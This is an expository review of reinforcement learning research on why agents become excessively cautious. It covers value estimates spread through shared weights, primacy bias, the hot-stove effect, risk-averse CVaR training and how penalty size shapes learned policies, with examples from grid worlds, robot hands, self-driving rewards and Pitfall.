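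A table of value estimates would not spread a penalty this way. In Jueng's grid, a fall into a pit hardly changes the estimates for earlier moves, because those depend on the best move available in the next cell.

A neural network has no separate entry for each cell. It computes all its estimates from the same weights, so changing the weights to correct one estimate changes others too. The simplest case is a linear network, which describes each state by a list of features φ(s) and multiplies them by a list of weights. After an error δ in state s, with learning rate α, the estimate for another state s′ changes by

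ΔQ(s′) = α δ φ(s) · φ(s′)

The dot product in the last term measures how similarly the network represents the two states. Suppose it is 1 for a state with itself and 0.8 for a cell beside the water and its inland neighbour. If the agent enters the water with a penalty of 10, an initial estimate of 0 and α = 0.3, the estimate for the cell by the water falls by 3. The estimate for the neighbour falls by 2.4, even though the agent has never been penalised there. If the network does not yet distinguish well between actions, the estimates for safe moves fall as well. The highest estimate in the next cell then no longer keeps the penalty from lowering the estimates for earlier cells.

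The low estimates are slow to recover. A safe move on the island gives no reward, so the update rule moves its estimate toward γ times the highest estimate in the next cell. If every estimate is −2.4 and γ = 0.99, the target is −2.376, which is hardly an improvement. Reaching the goal would raise the estimates much faster, but an agent that has retreated to the start no longer reaches it. The cells the agent visits most recover first, which would explain why it keeps returning to them. Mani and colleagues did not test this account step by step, but it fits the low estimates and the shuttling they observed.

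Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* for a learner that can answer a question or abstain. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and abstaining gives 0, so the best policy is to answer whenever the probability of being correct exceeds λ/(1 + λ). If each question has its own parameter, training takes the learner close to this policy. If the questions share parameters, and answering all of them would lose points on average, training can push the learner toward abstaining on every question, even those it would probably get right. This happens because losses on the hard questions lower a shared term that also controls whether the learner answers the easy ones.

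The proof covers a simplified model with a particular kind of shared readout, so it does not apply directly to a DQN agent on an island. But it isolates sharing as a cause, because the reward and the questions are the same with and without sharing. The model also includes the feedback from the beginner's trap. As the probability of answering falls toward zero, so does the learning signal that could raise it.

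### Primacy bias

Mani and colleagues attribute much of the excessive caution to primacy bias, a tendency to learn too much from early experience. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term and demonstrated the bias in agents that train repeatedly on past experience stored in a replay buffer.

In one experiment, a SAC agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 data points, and its networks were updated 100,000 times on them before normal training resumed. After almost a million further steps, the agent had still not recovered. In another experiment, an agent performed badly when it was updated nine times for every step it took. A new agent with fresh networks, trained on all the data the first had collected, learned quickly and came close to the best possible performance, so the first agent had collected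 the experience it needed but could no longer learn from it.

One remedy was to reset part or all of the agent's networks at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. With these resets, average scores rose from 501 to 656 for SAC on a set of simulated control tasks, and from 0.38 to 0.48 for another algorithm on 26 Atari games.

None of this required penalties, and it only partly matches the behaviour of the cautious agents. The agents in MysteryPath never reached the goal, so even a new network trained on their data would have had no success to learn from. Nikishin and colleagues describe an agent that cannot learn from good data, whereas a penalised agent may stop collecting good data. The two problems can make each other worse. An agent that has learned too much from its first few falls avoids the places where it fell, so it never gathers the experience that would correct its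 estimates, a pattern known as the hot-stove effect.

Another result from Mani and colleagues suggests that primacy bias is not the full explanation. When they applied periodic resets to their DQN agent, it failed many more times during training and did not perform significantly better. If the agent already had the experience it needed and its networks were stuck, a reset should have helped, as it did in 2022. The extra failures make sense, because an agent that forgets what it has learned about water is likely to walk into it again. Resets are therefore a poor remedy where failures during training do serious harm.

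### A hand that does not move

Designers who care about safety often set a limit on failures instead of choosing a penalty. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), for example, keeps a cost separate from the reward and searches for the policy with the highest return among those whose expected cost stays under the limit. A tighter limit works like a heavier penalty. Other algorithms apply a penalty directly by subtracting a weighted cost from the reward and raising the weight whenever the agent exceeds the limit.

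Mani and colleagues applied CPO to a simulated robot hand with 24 joints that has to turn a pen to a given orientation. Dropping the pen has a cost of 1 and can happen only once per episode. As they tightened the limit on expected cost, the hand dropped the pen less often but also became more conservative. At a limit of 0.01, or roughly one drop per hundred episodes, it learned nothing about the task and did not move.

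This looks like the beginner's trap in another form. An untrained hand that tries to turn a pen will probably drop it far more often than the limit of once in a hundred attempts, so CPO pushes it toward keeping still, the one thing it can already do within the limit. Unlike a limit, a penalty at least lets an agent trade some drops for a higher reward.

Mani and colleagues call the motionless policy a local optimum. They may well be right, but they do not report a policy that turns the pen successfully while staying within the limit of 0.01. If no such policy exists, or if the network cannot represent one, keeping still could be close to the best policy under that limit. The evidence for an exploration failure is stronger in MysteryPath, where agents given a bonus found policies with a higher return under the same penalty.

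### Measuring the distance to danger

The agent that knew its distance from the water did well, but designers usually cannot supply such a measure, so Mani and colleagues had agents learn one from experience. At the end of each episode, their method labels every state the agent visited with the number of steps that remained before the failure. If there was no failure, every state gets the largest possible label, which is 40 or 80 steps depending on the task. A separate network learns to predict the label from the state. It outputs a set of probabilities, which can show, for example, that failure is likely within four steps or unlikely within 40. The method then adds this prediction, which the researchers call a safety representation, to every observation the agent receives.

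The reward and the cost limit stay the same, but the agent's networks can use the prediction to distinguish a cell beside the water from one further inland, so a penalty in one is less likely to affect what the agent learns about the other. The predictor trains on data from many recent versions of the policy, so it also learns about states that the current policy no longer visits.

The researchers added safety representations to six existing algorithms. The table gives the results for CPO at the end of training, averaged over five runs. In the driving task, a car must get through traffic without colliding. In the other two, a simple simulated robot must reach a goal or press the right button while avoiding hazards.

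| Task | Measure | CPO | CPO with safety representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | return | 4,154 | 7,176 |
| | drops during training | 6,667 | 4,797 |
| Driving | success rate | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| | total cost during training | 2,715 | 1,997 |
| Reaching a goal | return | 6.25 | 11.63 |
| | cost per 100 steps | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Pressing buttons | return | 0.91 | 2.21 |
| | cost per 100 steps | 1.64 | 1.53 |

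CPO on its own was worse at the tasks and also less safe during training, so greater safety does not explain its poor returns. The other three algorithms tested on all four tasks improved in the same direction, although sometimes only slightly. Results varied widely between runs. In driving, for example, the average success rate was 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.34, so some runs probably gained much less than the average suggests.

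The advantage seems to come from how the representation is built. Mani and colleagues tried replacing the representation with a single number, the probability that the current policy would fail. This did not help, probably because CPO already estimates something similar. Predicting the full distribution of steps to failure helped, but less when the predictor learned only from the latest policy's data.

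The safety representation also helped an agent learn a new task. A new agent learning to reach a goal received the output of a frozen predictor trained on the button-pressing task. It learned faster than an agent using CPO alone and came within the cost limit sooner. By the end of training, however, an agent that had learned its safety representation from scratch on the new task did better, because the hazards in the two tasks are distributed differently. Letting the transferred predictor continue to learn removed this disadvantage and kept part of the head start. The predictor transferred information about where the danger lies, which is easier to reuse than a general reluctance to move.

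The method has limitations. If a long one-way track ends in a hazard, its first cell is already dangerous because the agent cannot turn back, but the predictor rates it as safe because the hazard is many steps away. The method also treats all failures as equally bad, and it cannot prevent the first ones because it needs failures to learn from.

It is also unclear how much the method helps when agents are under extreme pressure to avoid failure. On the pen task and three walking and running tasks, agents learned nothing about the task when the cost limit was zero, so Mani and colleagues set it to 0.1 for agents with and without safety representations. They separately varied the weight on safety during training on the pen task and one of the walking tasks. Agents with the representation had higher returns for a given number of failures, but they too performed worse as that weight increased.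 All of these tasks are simulations, and the clearest demonstration of uniformly low value estimates comes from a single algorithm on a small grid.

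## How does a learner come to avoid risks it was never told to avoid?

A learner sometimes avoids an option only because its results vary. This can happen even when the option's average reward is at least as high as the alternative's and nothing in the reward or the algorithm favours steady results. One cause is that learners stop gathering evidence about options that have given poor results.

### The hot-stove effect

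A learner tends to repeat what has worked. It keeps choosing an option that looks better than it is, and so discovers the mistake, but it avoids an option that looks worse than it is, so that mistake persists. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. They were writing about people and organisations, whose caution others had attributed to temperament or culture, but the argument applies to any learner that repeats its successes.

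Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between a safe option, which always gives a reward of 0, and a risky one. It estimates the risky option's value as the average reward that option has given so far. It chooses the risky option until this average falls below 0, then switches to the safe one. Choosing the safe option gives it no new information about the risky one, so it never switches back.

Suppose a risky option gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal chance, and a learner leaves it once its running total drops below the starting point. Half of all learners get −1 on the first try and leave. About 25% are still choosing the risky option after 10 tries, and 8% after 100. Every learner eventually leaves, because a total that is equally likely to rise or fall will at some point drop below where it started. Leaving doesn't reduce their expected reward, since both options are worth 0 on average,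 but an observer could easily conclude that the learners dislike risk.

Now suppose the risky option pays +1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. It is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 per try on average, so a learner should never abandon it. But a loss in any of the first five tries takes the learner's total below 0, and the 41% of learners who have such a loss abandon the option. Others abandon it later, which brings the share to about 56%.

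A counting argument gives the exact share of learners that drop the risky option. If a learner had to keep choosing the option forever, its total would rise by 0.4 per try on average. The total rises by only one point at a time, so it visits every whole number on its way up and leaves each one for the last time exactly once. It climbs about 0.4n levels in n tries, so the probability that any given try leaves a level for good is 0.4. Such a try must be a win, which has probability 0.9, and the total must never fall below its new level afterwards. If q is the probability of never falling below the current level, then 0.9q = 0.4 and q ≈ 0.44. The other 56% of learners fall below their starting level at some point and drop the option.

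Whether learners abandon an option depends on the spread of its rewards as well as their average. An option that gives a reward of +1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3 also averages 0.4 per try, but only 43% of learners abandon it.

Denrell and March found that the bias shrinks when learners adapt slowly, act imprecisely or remember unreliably. In the example, a learner that had to try the risky option 50 times before judging it would have a negative average only 6% of the time at that point. But such a learner also sticks longer with options that really are bad.

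### Learners that keep exploring

The greedy learner in the example never tries a rejected option again, but most reinforcement learning agents do. Many, like Jueng's grid agent, are ε-greedy, meaning they choose at random with probability ε. Haupt and Narayanan (2022) proved in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* that an ε-greedy learner can still end up choosing the safe option almost every time.

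They prove that the probability of the learner picking the safe option tends to 1 under three conditions. First, the probability ε of a random choice must shrink toward zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all rounds is infinite, as it is when ε = 1/t in round t. Second, the safe option must always pay the same amount, and no other option may have a higher average payoff. Third, the other options' payoffs must be continuous and symmetric around their averages, although the result also holds for a payoff of +1 or −1 with equal chance.

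To see why, suppose two options, one of them risky, are both worth 0 on average. While the running total of the risky payoffs is above 0, the learner picks the risky option in nearly every round, so the total changes often. While the total is below 0, the learner picks the risky option only in occasional random choices, so the total rarely changes. Each change is as likely to be up as down, but the total spends many more rounds below 0 than above it. If ε stayed at 0.1, the risky option would have the higher average for only about 19% of learners at any late round. At ε = 0.01 the figure would be about 7%, and it goes to zero as ε does.

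The conditions are there partly to make the proof easier. In simulations, Haupt and Narayanan found the same preference with lopsided payoffs. When even the steadiest option's payoffs varied a little, learners still favoured it, though no longer exclusively.

When the two options have equal average rewards, preferring the safe one does not reduce the learner's average reward. If the risky option is better, the same exploration schedule guarantees that the learner eventually finds this out, but possibly only after a long time. Haupt and Narayanan simulated a safe option that gave a reward of 0, a risky one that gave anything from −1 to 1.2 with an average of 0.1, and a bad one that always gave −1. With ε = 1/t, the learners' bias against the risky option lasted a long time, because this schedule produces only about ten random choices in the first 10,000 rounds, and about three of those fall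 on the risky option. A learner that underestimates the risky option early on therefore gets very little new evidence to correct its estimate. Haupt and Narayanan give the example of a lender that turns down applicants from a group with variable credit records and so never learns that they would have repaid.

They propose two corrections:

- Reweighting divides each payoff by the square root of the probability with which the learner chose that option. A payoff from a choice that had a 5% chance counts about 4.5 times as much. This makes the running total vary equally on both sides of zero, so the learner has no reason to linger on one side.
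- Optimism adds ρ√(log t / N) to the average of each option, where N is the number of times the learner has tried it and ρ sets the strength of the correction. The addition grows while the learner neglects an option, much like an exploration bonus.

Reweighting restores neutrality between two options worth 0 on average, one with a fixed payoff, if ε shrinks more slowly than 1/√t. It failed in simulations with a third option or with too little exploration. Dividing by the full probability gives an unbiased estimate of each payoff but makes the learner seek risk. Optimism works for any number of options if ρ is large enough, but it can be slow. In the earlier example, a learner that lost 5 points on its first try would wait about 800 rounds before trying again at ρ = 2, the value used in two of Haupt and Narayanan's simulations.

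### Fewer samples are enough

A learner can become too pessimistic about an option even if it always goes back to it after disappointing results. Denrell (2024) showed in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that sampling the option less often after such results is enough to cause this bias. In his illustration, a learner draws two payoffs from a distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It draws ten more if their average is positive and one more otherwise, then averages all its draws. The mean of these final averages is −0.141, and 58.7% of them are negative.

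Suppose the first two payoffs average +1. Ten more draws, worth 0 on average, bring the expected final average down to 2/12 ≈ 0.17. If the first two average −1, a single further draw brings the expected final average up only to −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but the learner corrects the good ones more thoroughly. The bias grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the payoffs, so the learner underestimates an option more when its results vary more.

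Denrell proved that this holds for any distribution of payoffs, as long as the learner takes more samples after a better first impression. It also holds for learners that give recent payoffs more weight, as Q-learning does with a fixed learning rate. The bias reverses if the learner takes more samples after a bad first impression than after a good one. The bias eventually disappears as samples accumulate.

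Learners can become too pessimistic even when they allow correctly for how little evidence they have. Denrell examined Bayesian learners, which start from a correct prior belief about how good options tend to be and revise it by the rules of probability, changing it less when the evidence is thin. Their beliefs are unbiased on average, but most of the learners end up too pessimistic, with beliefs below the mean of the prior. When the true values had mean 0 and variance 1 and the payoffs varied around them with variance 5, 57.7% of learners ended with a negative belief. With a payoff variance of 1, the figure was 53.4%.

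Most learners can be pessimistic even when the average belief is not, because the pessimists have seen little and hold mildly negative beliefs, while the optimists, who are fewer, have seen more and hold strongly positive ones. These learners make no error in reasoning, so the fact that most of them are cautious is weak evidence that they process bad news wrongly.

### Caution by design

Designers also build risk aversion into learners on purpose, for example by giving bad surprises more weight than good ones. Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed one such rule in 2002. It multiplies positive errors in the value update by 1 − κ and negative errors by 1 + κ, where κ lies between −1 and 1. A positive κ makes the learner risk-averse.

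In the example with payoffs of +1 and −5, the estimate for the risky option settles at the value v where the upward and downward corrections balance:

0.9 (1 − κ)(1 − v) = 0.1 (1 + κ)(v + 5)

At κ = 0 this gives the true average of 0.4. At κ = 0.5, where bad surprises count three times as much as good ones, it gives −0.5, so the learner prefers the safe option. The learner switches when bad surprises count 1.8 times as much as good ones.

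This learner may behave exactly like one affected by the hot-stove effect, but we can tell them apart by making both take the risky option a few hundred times. The hot-stove learner's average will approach 0.4, and it will probably go back to the risky option. The first learner's estimate will stay near −0.5 however many outcomes it sees, because that is the correct value under its own rule.

Another approach is to maximise the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α. Some researchers also use CVaR to model human worry. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average. For a single try of the risky option, the CVaR is −5 at α = 0.1 and −2 at α = 0.2, and it is positive only when α is above 0.6.

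CVaR leads to less caution than those figures suggest when it is measured over whole episodes. If an episode consists of 100 tries, the average return in the worst tenth of episodes is still about 7 points, so a learner that maximises CVaR at α = 0.1 should take the gamble every time. The learner's caution depends on how much bad luck can average out before the episode ends.

### Training that overlooks success

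An agent that maximises CVaR may be cautious in ways its objective does not justify. The standard training method runs a batch of episodes, keeps the worst fraction α, and adjusts the policy to improve those. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) showed in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that this method can cause the learner to miss good behaviour, a problem they call blindness to success.

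The main example is a maze in which the agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 for each step, up to a maximum of 32. The short path crosses a zone where, one time in five, a guard demands a payment that averages 32 points. The short path has the higher average return, but a longer path that avoids the zone does better in the worst 5% of episodes. The standard method, trained on that worst 5%, failed to learn the long path.

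During training, the agent found the long path and took it in up to half of the episodes in a batch. None of these episodes was among the worst 5%, so none affected the policy. In most batches, the agent reached neither the guard nor the target in any of the worst episodes, and each scored exactly −32. The method weights each of the worst episodes by how far its return falls below the threshold that separates them from the rest. When they all score −32, the threshold is also −32, so every weight is zero and learning stops.

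Larger batches do not solve this. Greenberg and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of episodes share the lowest return and the method trains on the worst 5% of a 400-episode batch, the chance of escaping within a million training steps is below one in ten million.

The remedy starts training on all episodes and gradually narrows to the worst ones, so that successes affect the policy early on. It also uses a sampler to make difficult conditions, such as a costly guard, more frequent. The agent needed both parts in the maze, because it learned the short path without the sampler and failed to learn from its successes without the gradual narrowing. The sampler requires some control over the training conditions, which is easier to arrange in a simulator.

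The caution that results from blindness does not make an agent safer. In a driving simulation where the goal was to do well in the worst 1% of episodes, the standard risk-averse agent did worse on that measure than an agent trained only for a high average. Training with the two-part remedy reduced the cost in those episodes by 28% compared with both agents.

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case of unjustified inaction. An agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with a 0.8 probability of winning, and aims to maximise its average result in the worst 20% of games. An agent trained with the standard method learned to bet nothing, although betting an eighth of its tokens every time would have gained it about 1.2 tokens on average even in those games. It had therefore failed to explore enough to find a better policy under its own cautious objective.

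Their alternative is to train on every episode but count any return above a cap as equal to the cap. A very good episode then earns no more credit than a decent one, but the agent can still learn from it. They prove that the best policy under capped returns is also the best policy for CVaR if the cap equals the return that separates the worst fraction α of episodes from the rest under the best CVaR policy. Designers rarely know that return in advance, so the method estimates it during training and keeps the cap above a minimum, which can be slightly above what an agent earns by doing nothing.

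In a harder version of the maze, without the limit on step costs, the standard method never reached the goal in six runs. A variant based on PPO found the long path in two runs and the short path in one, and did not reach the goal in the other three. Return capping found the long path in all six. But when Mead and colleagues set the minimum cap high, agents settled on the short path and never discovered the long one.

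*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) again found that the standard method learned no reasonable policy in a similar maze. Return capping reached high returns there but did not always settle on the long path. Luo and Delage's method adds a second learning signal, which uses every episode and is based on estimates of the whole range of possible returns, and it converged quickly to the long path. These are small simulated tasks that the researchers modified to make risk-averse behaviour easy to recognise, so they are better evidence that the failure exists than of how often it occurs in practice.

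Optimism helps here, as it does with the hot-stove effect. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (2019) argues that efficient exploration may matter even more when the goal is to avoid bad outcomes, and it uses optimistic estimates of CVaR to find a cautious policy quickly. An agent trained this way may take considerable risks while it learns, because only the final policy is meant to be cautious.

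### Walking near a cliff

Caution can also come from an agent's accurate expectation of its own mistakes. The standard illustration is the cliff-walking task in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. The grid is 12 cells wide and 4 high, with the start in the bottom-left corner and the goal in the bottom-right. The ten cells between them are a cliff. Each move gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest route runs along the edge and takes 13 moves. The agent is ε-greedy with ε = 0.1.

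Q-learning learns the route along the edge. SARSA, a closely related algorithm, learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. The only difference is that Q-learning's update uses the highest estimate among the next actions, whereas SARSA's uses the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next, which is sometimes random.

The difference matters a great deal beside a cliff. One time in ten the agent picks one of four directions at random, so at each cell along the edge it has a 2.5% chance of stepping off. Over the ten cells above the cliff, the chance of at least one fall is at least 22%, and each fall gives a reward of −100. Walking one row further up takes only two more moves, and a single random move there cannot take the agent off the cliff. SARSA's estimates include the random moves, so it gives the cells along the edge low values. Q-learning gives the same cells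 high values because its estimates assume that the agent will always take the best action from the next step on.

During training, SARSA earns more reward per episode because the Q-learning agent keeps falling off the edge. If exploration then stops completely, Q-learning's route is better because SARSA's detour wastes moves. If ε instead shrinks gradually, SARSA also comes to favour the route along the edge. SARSA's caution is therefore sensible only if the agent will keep making random moves.

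Raising ε has opposite effects on these two sources of caution. It gives a hot-stove learner more chances to correct an early estimate that was too low, but it makes a SARSA agent keep further from the edge.

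## How does the size of the penalty change what is learned?

If the penalty for an accident is too small, the best policy may still include the accident, but too large a penalty can slow or stop learning. Designers therefore want the smallest penalty that makes safe behaviour best, and in a small environment they can calculate it.

### The smallest sufficient penalty

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) uses a world of four states to show how large a penalty must be to make the safe route the best policy. From the start, one action leads to an unsafe state, where the episode ends, and the other leads to a middle state one move from the goal. Each move on the safe route gives −1 and there is no discounting, so that route returns −2. If the move into the unsafe state also gives −1, going there is the best policy because it ends the episode sooner. Heading for the goal becomes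 best only when the penalty for the unsafe state is above 2.

Chance raises this threshold. Suppose that each action at the start has the opposite effect with probability p, and that each attempt to leave the middle state fails with probability p. The agent then needs 1/(1 − p) moves on average to get from the middle state to the goal. As long as p is below one half, the safe action is better only if

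P > 1 + 1/(1 − p)

The threshold is 2 if the agent never slips and about 2.33 at p = 0.25.

For larger worlds, the researchers propose a general formula for the size of the penalty, (R_max − R_min) × D / C. R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards, and D is the longest expected length of an episode. C, a measure of control, is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of a safe ending. The product (R_max − R_min) × D is an upper limit on how much ordinary reward an agent could gain by accepting more risk. Dividing by C makes the penalty larger when outcomes depend mostly on chance, because a careful policy then avoids only some accidents.

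Nangue Tasse and colleagues present this formula as giving the exact penalty below which the best policy is always unsafe, but their own example contradicts that. At p = 0.25, D is 2 and C is 0.5, so the formula gives 4, although any penalty above 2.33 is enough. The formula is better read as giving a penalty that is sufficient but sometimes larger than necessary.

In a deterministic environment, a larger penalty than necessary does not make the best policy worse. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that in such an environment some finite penalty always makes the best policy avoid failure wherever it can, while earning as much as any safe policy could. Every larger penalty has the same effect, because a policy that never fails has the same return whatever the penalty, while one that fails loses more as the penalty grows.

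The threshold depends on the discount factor as well as on the rewards. Suppose a shortcut earns one extra point now but makes a failure unavoidable 100 steps later. At γ = 0.99, discounting reduces a penalty that far away to 37% of its size, so the penalty has to exceed about 2.7 to outweigh the extra point.

The theorem compares policies and doesn't cover how an agent finds the best one. In the four-state world without chance, penalties of 3 and 3,000 have the same best policy, but each mistake an agent makes while learning is penalized a thousand times as heavily with the larger one. Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large penalty may lead to poor exploration or numerical problems in practice, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best.

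### Lava on a slippery floor

Nangue Tasse and colleagues measured this trade-off in a grid where the agent starts beside a lava cell. Reaching the goal gives +1 and each step gives −0.1. A random move replaces the agent's chosen move a quarter of the time. The researchers trained Q-learning agents for 10,000 episodes with lava penalties ranging from 0 to 5. Agents with small penalties learned unsafe policies that ended their episodes early. Agents with large penalties failed less often but took longer to settle on a policy. The researchers' plots are normalised, so they show the direction of the trade-off but not its size.

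The delay probably has two causes. Safer routes are longer, so each episode takes more steps. A large penalty also makes the value estimates more sensitive to bad luck. These agents correct a tenth of the error at each update, so with a penalty of 5, one slip into the lava lowers an estimate of zero to −0.5, equivalent to five extra steps. The hot-stove effect may then keep the agent away from a reasonable move for some time.

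On a slippery floor, raising the penalty can also keep changing the best policy. Take the rewards from the lava grid and three invented routes to the goal:

| Route | Steps | Chance of falling in | Best when the penalty is |
|---|---|---|---|
| beside the lava | 5 | 10% | below about 3.4 |
| short detour | 9 | 1% | between about 3.4 and 219 |
| long detour | 20 | 0.5% | above 219 |

The last detour adds 11 steps to avoid one fall in 200 attempts. Nangue Tasse and colleagues define a safe policy as one that minimises the chance of failure, however long it takes, so by their definition only the long detour is safe. They acknowledge that their method produces very risk-averse policies.

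One method lets the agent estimate the penalty while it learns. It sets the penalty to the lowest value estimate so far minus the highest, or to the lowest reward if that is more negative. In a lava grid, this gave a good balance between failures and learning time, and the agent estimated larger penalties when the floor was more slippery. But because the rule keeps the most extreme estimates, the penalty can never shrink, even if an early estimate was badly wrong.

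They also tested the method on a simulated robot that must reach a goal among hazards, where a collision ends the episode. With a collision penalty of 1, an ordinary policy-gradient agent earned high returns but crashed often. CPO and another constrained method did the same, even with a cost limit of zero, the kind of limit that left the simulated hand motionless. The agent that estimated its own penalty crashed far less and still reached the goal, but its returns were lower.

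### Cars that should stay parked

Published rewards for self-driving cars suggest that designers often set penalties too low. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers and had enough information to calculate returns for nine of the rewards. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Under seven of the nine rewards, the crash had the higher return. An agent that learned perfectly from one of these seven would choose a certain collision over staying parked.

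The two remaining rewards could still tolerate far too many crashes, so the researchers used a second test, based on indifference points. Suppose a trip succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash halfway. The indifference point is the p at which driving and staying parked have equal value:

p × return of a successful trip + (1 − p) × return of a crash = return of staying parked

Knox and colleagues converted this probability into a distance driven per collision. In the simplest case, the car earns one point per kilometre, loses P points in a crash and gets nothing for staying parked. A car that averages K kilometres between crashes earns K points for every P it loses, so driving is better than parking whenever K is above P. A designer who wants the car to drive only if it averages at least 100,000 km between crashes has to set a penalty of 100,000 points. With a penalty of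 10, driving is better than parking even for a car that crashes every 11 km.

Even the strictest of the nine rewards would make driving worthwhile for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers estimate a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 would. That estimate is rough, but a gap this large leaves plenty of room for error. One of the rewards came from a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.

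A reasonable objection to larger penalties is the beginner's trap, in which a realistic penalty could teach a car not to move before it has learned to drive. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but argue that the reward should describe the task and not the learner's current ability. They suggest starting with a good policy, or with a small penalty that gradually rises to its proper value, as the designers of the walking robots did. If the car earns one point per kilometre, the penalty would have to stay below the number of kilometres it currently drives between crashes. A car that crashes every 5 km still gains by driving if the penalty is 4, but does better to stay parked if it is 100,000.

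Designers may set the penalties so low because they tune rewards by trial and error. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards this way until the agent learned a satisfactory policy. If a realistic penalty makes an agent stop driving early in training, designers who work this way will tend to reject it.

### An ultra-cautious runner

The opposite mistake appeared in a 2017 competition to make a simulated human skeleton run as far as possible in ten seconds by controlling its muscles. *Learning to Run challenge solutions* (Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues, 2018) collects reports from eight of the teams. One team, Michalewski, Miłoś and Osiński, penalised falls and got what they called an "ultra-cautious agent". It completed every episode, but its average speed dropped sharply.

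The team does not give the size of the penalty, so we cannot tell whether slow running was the best policy under the new reward. Results from the competition give a rough idea of how large the penalty would have needed to be. Before this experiment, the same team had a slow, steady walker that scored about 20 points, roughly one per metre. Another team's runner averaged 32.1 but fell in 25 of 100 test runs. Assuming the walker never fell, the runner would still have scored higher on average unless the penalty for a fall was more than about 48 points.

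The second team, Huang and Zhou, reduced falls without adding a penalty. They noticed that their agent's value network usually gave disastrous actions low values, but the policy network produced only one action at a time, so the agent had no alternative. They used ten policy networks to generate actions and ten value networks to choose among them. Falls dropped from 25 to 4 in 100 runs, and the average score rose from 32.1 to 39.3. For this runner, the penalty would have to exceed about 480 points before the steady walker did better.

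In an earlier stage of the competition, all the obstacles were near the start. Michalewski and colleagues used a slow, cautious agent to jump them in the first 200 steps, then gradually switched to an agent that ran 20% faster but had trained without obstacles.

### No middle setting

Raising a penalty does not always trade performance for safety at a steady rate. *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, from the machine-learning software company Weights & Biases, describes experiments in SafeLife, a set of grid worlds where patterns of living cells grow, move and collapse. Agents have a task to complete and receive a penalty for side effects, meaning damage to patterns unrelated to the task. The penalty is the amount of damage multiplied by a weight λ, and the experiments include agents trained at many values of λ.

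In one task, agents had to remove patterns. When the penalty weight λ was below about 0.35, changing it made little difference to performance or safety. Above that, performance fell quickly, at first with no improvement in safety. At somewhat higher weights, side effects dropped almost to zero as the agents gave up on the task.

That intermediate stage is evidence of a learning failure. If one policy earns more than another and does no more damage, it has the higher return at every penalty weight λ. The agents trained at slightly lower weights found policies that earned more for about the same damage, and those policies would also have been better at the higher weight. This assumes that the training reward measures performance and damage in the same way as the published results. At the highest weights, where the agents eventually did almost nothing, that may have been the best policy.

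A harder task required agents to create patterns in marked squares without disturbing others nearby. Some agents earned moderately high rewards and some caused little damage, but none did both. The experimenters' overall score counted damage heavily, and every agent scored below zero, worse than if it had done nothing until time ran out.

In the navigation task, agents had to reach an exit through regions of either fragile or robust patterns. Larger penalties reduced the damage, but the agents did not reliably learn to take the robust route at any penalty weight. They seem to have been unable to tell the two kinds of pattern apart well enough, which a larger penalty does not fix. Mani's DQN agent similarly failed to separate safe cells from dangerous ones.

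### Small losses, large treasures

Whether a penalty is large depends on the rewards the agent has found so far. In the Atari game Pitfall, an explorer searches 255 rooms for 32 treasures while avoiding obstacles. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) gives the maximum score as 112,000, an average of 3,500 per treasure. Many actions lose a few points. A 2,000-point treasure would make up for 2,000 one-point losses, so the losses are trivial to a player who knows where the treasures are.

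Early agents trained with DQN and similar algorithms scored zero or less, even with up to 22 billion frames of play. They stood still or moved back and forth near the start. The only rewards they had ever received were negative, so even a tiny penalty was enough to discourage movement, as in MysteryPath.

Reward clipping makes the problem worse. Many Atari agents, including the original DQN, clip rewards to between −1 and 1 so that the same settings work for games with very different scores. A 4,000-point treasure then gives a reward of 1, the same size as the penalty for losing one point. All 32 treasures together are worth 32 points, so an agent that suffers more than 32 losses while collecting them would do better to stand still. Clipping does not explain why the early agents never found a treasure, because the size of a reward has no effect on an agent that has not received it.

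*Memory Based Trajectory-conditioned Policies for Learning from Sparse Rewards* (Guo, Choi and colleagues, 2019) describes a maze in which two nearby apples give 1 point each, distant gold gives 10, and every step onto a rock gives −0.05. The best return is about 8.5, so an agent that collects only the gold must lose about 1.5 to rocks. Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 would reduce the gold to 1 point but leave the rock penalty unchanged. The trip to the gold would then return about −0.5, while the apples would still return 2. Collecting the apples would become the best policy, although it is a poor one under the original rewards.

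### How agents learned to play Pitfall

An agent can get past the small losses by assuming that untried actions might lead to high rewards. In *Fast Exploration with Simplified Models and Approximately Optimistic Planning*, Keramati, Whang and colleagues (2018) built an agent that learns simple rules for how objects interact and uses them to plan ahead. It treats every interaction it has not yet seen as if it gave the maximum reward. The agent found a treasure within 50 episodes in more than 80% of runs, although its average score over all episodes was still −193.5. It received the positions of objects directly, so it did not have to learn to recognise them on the screen.

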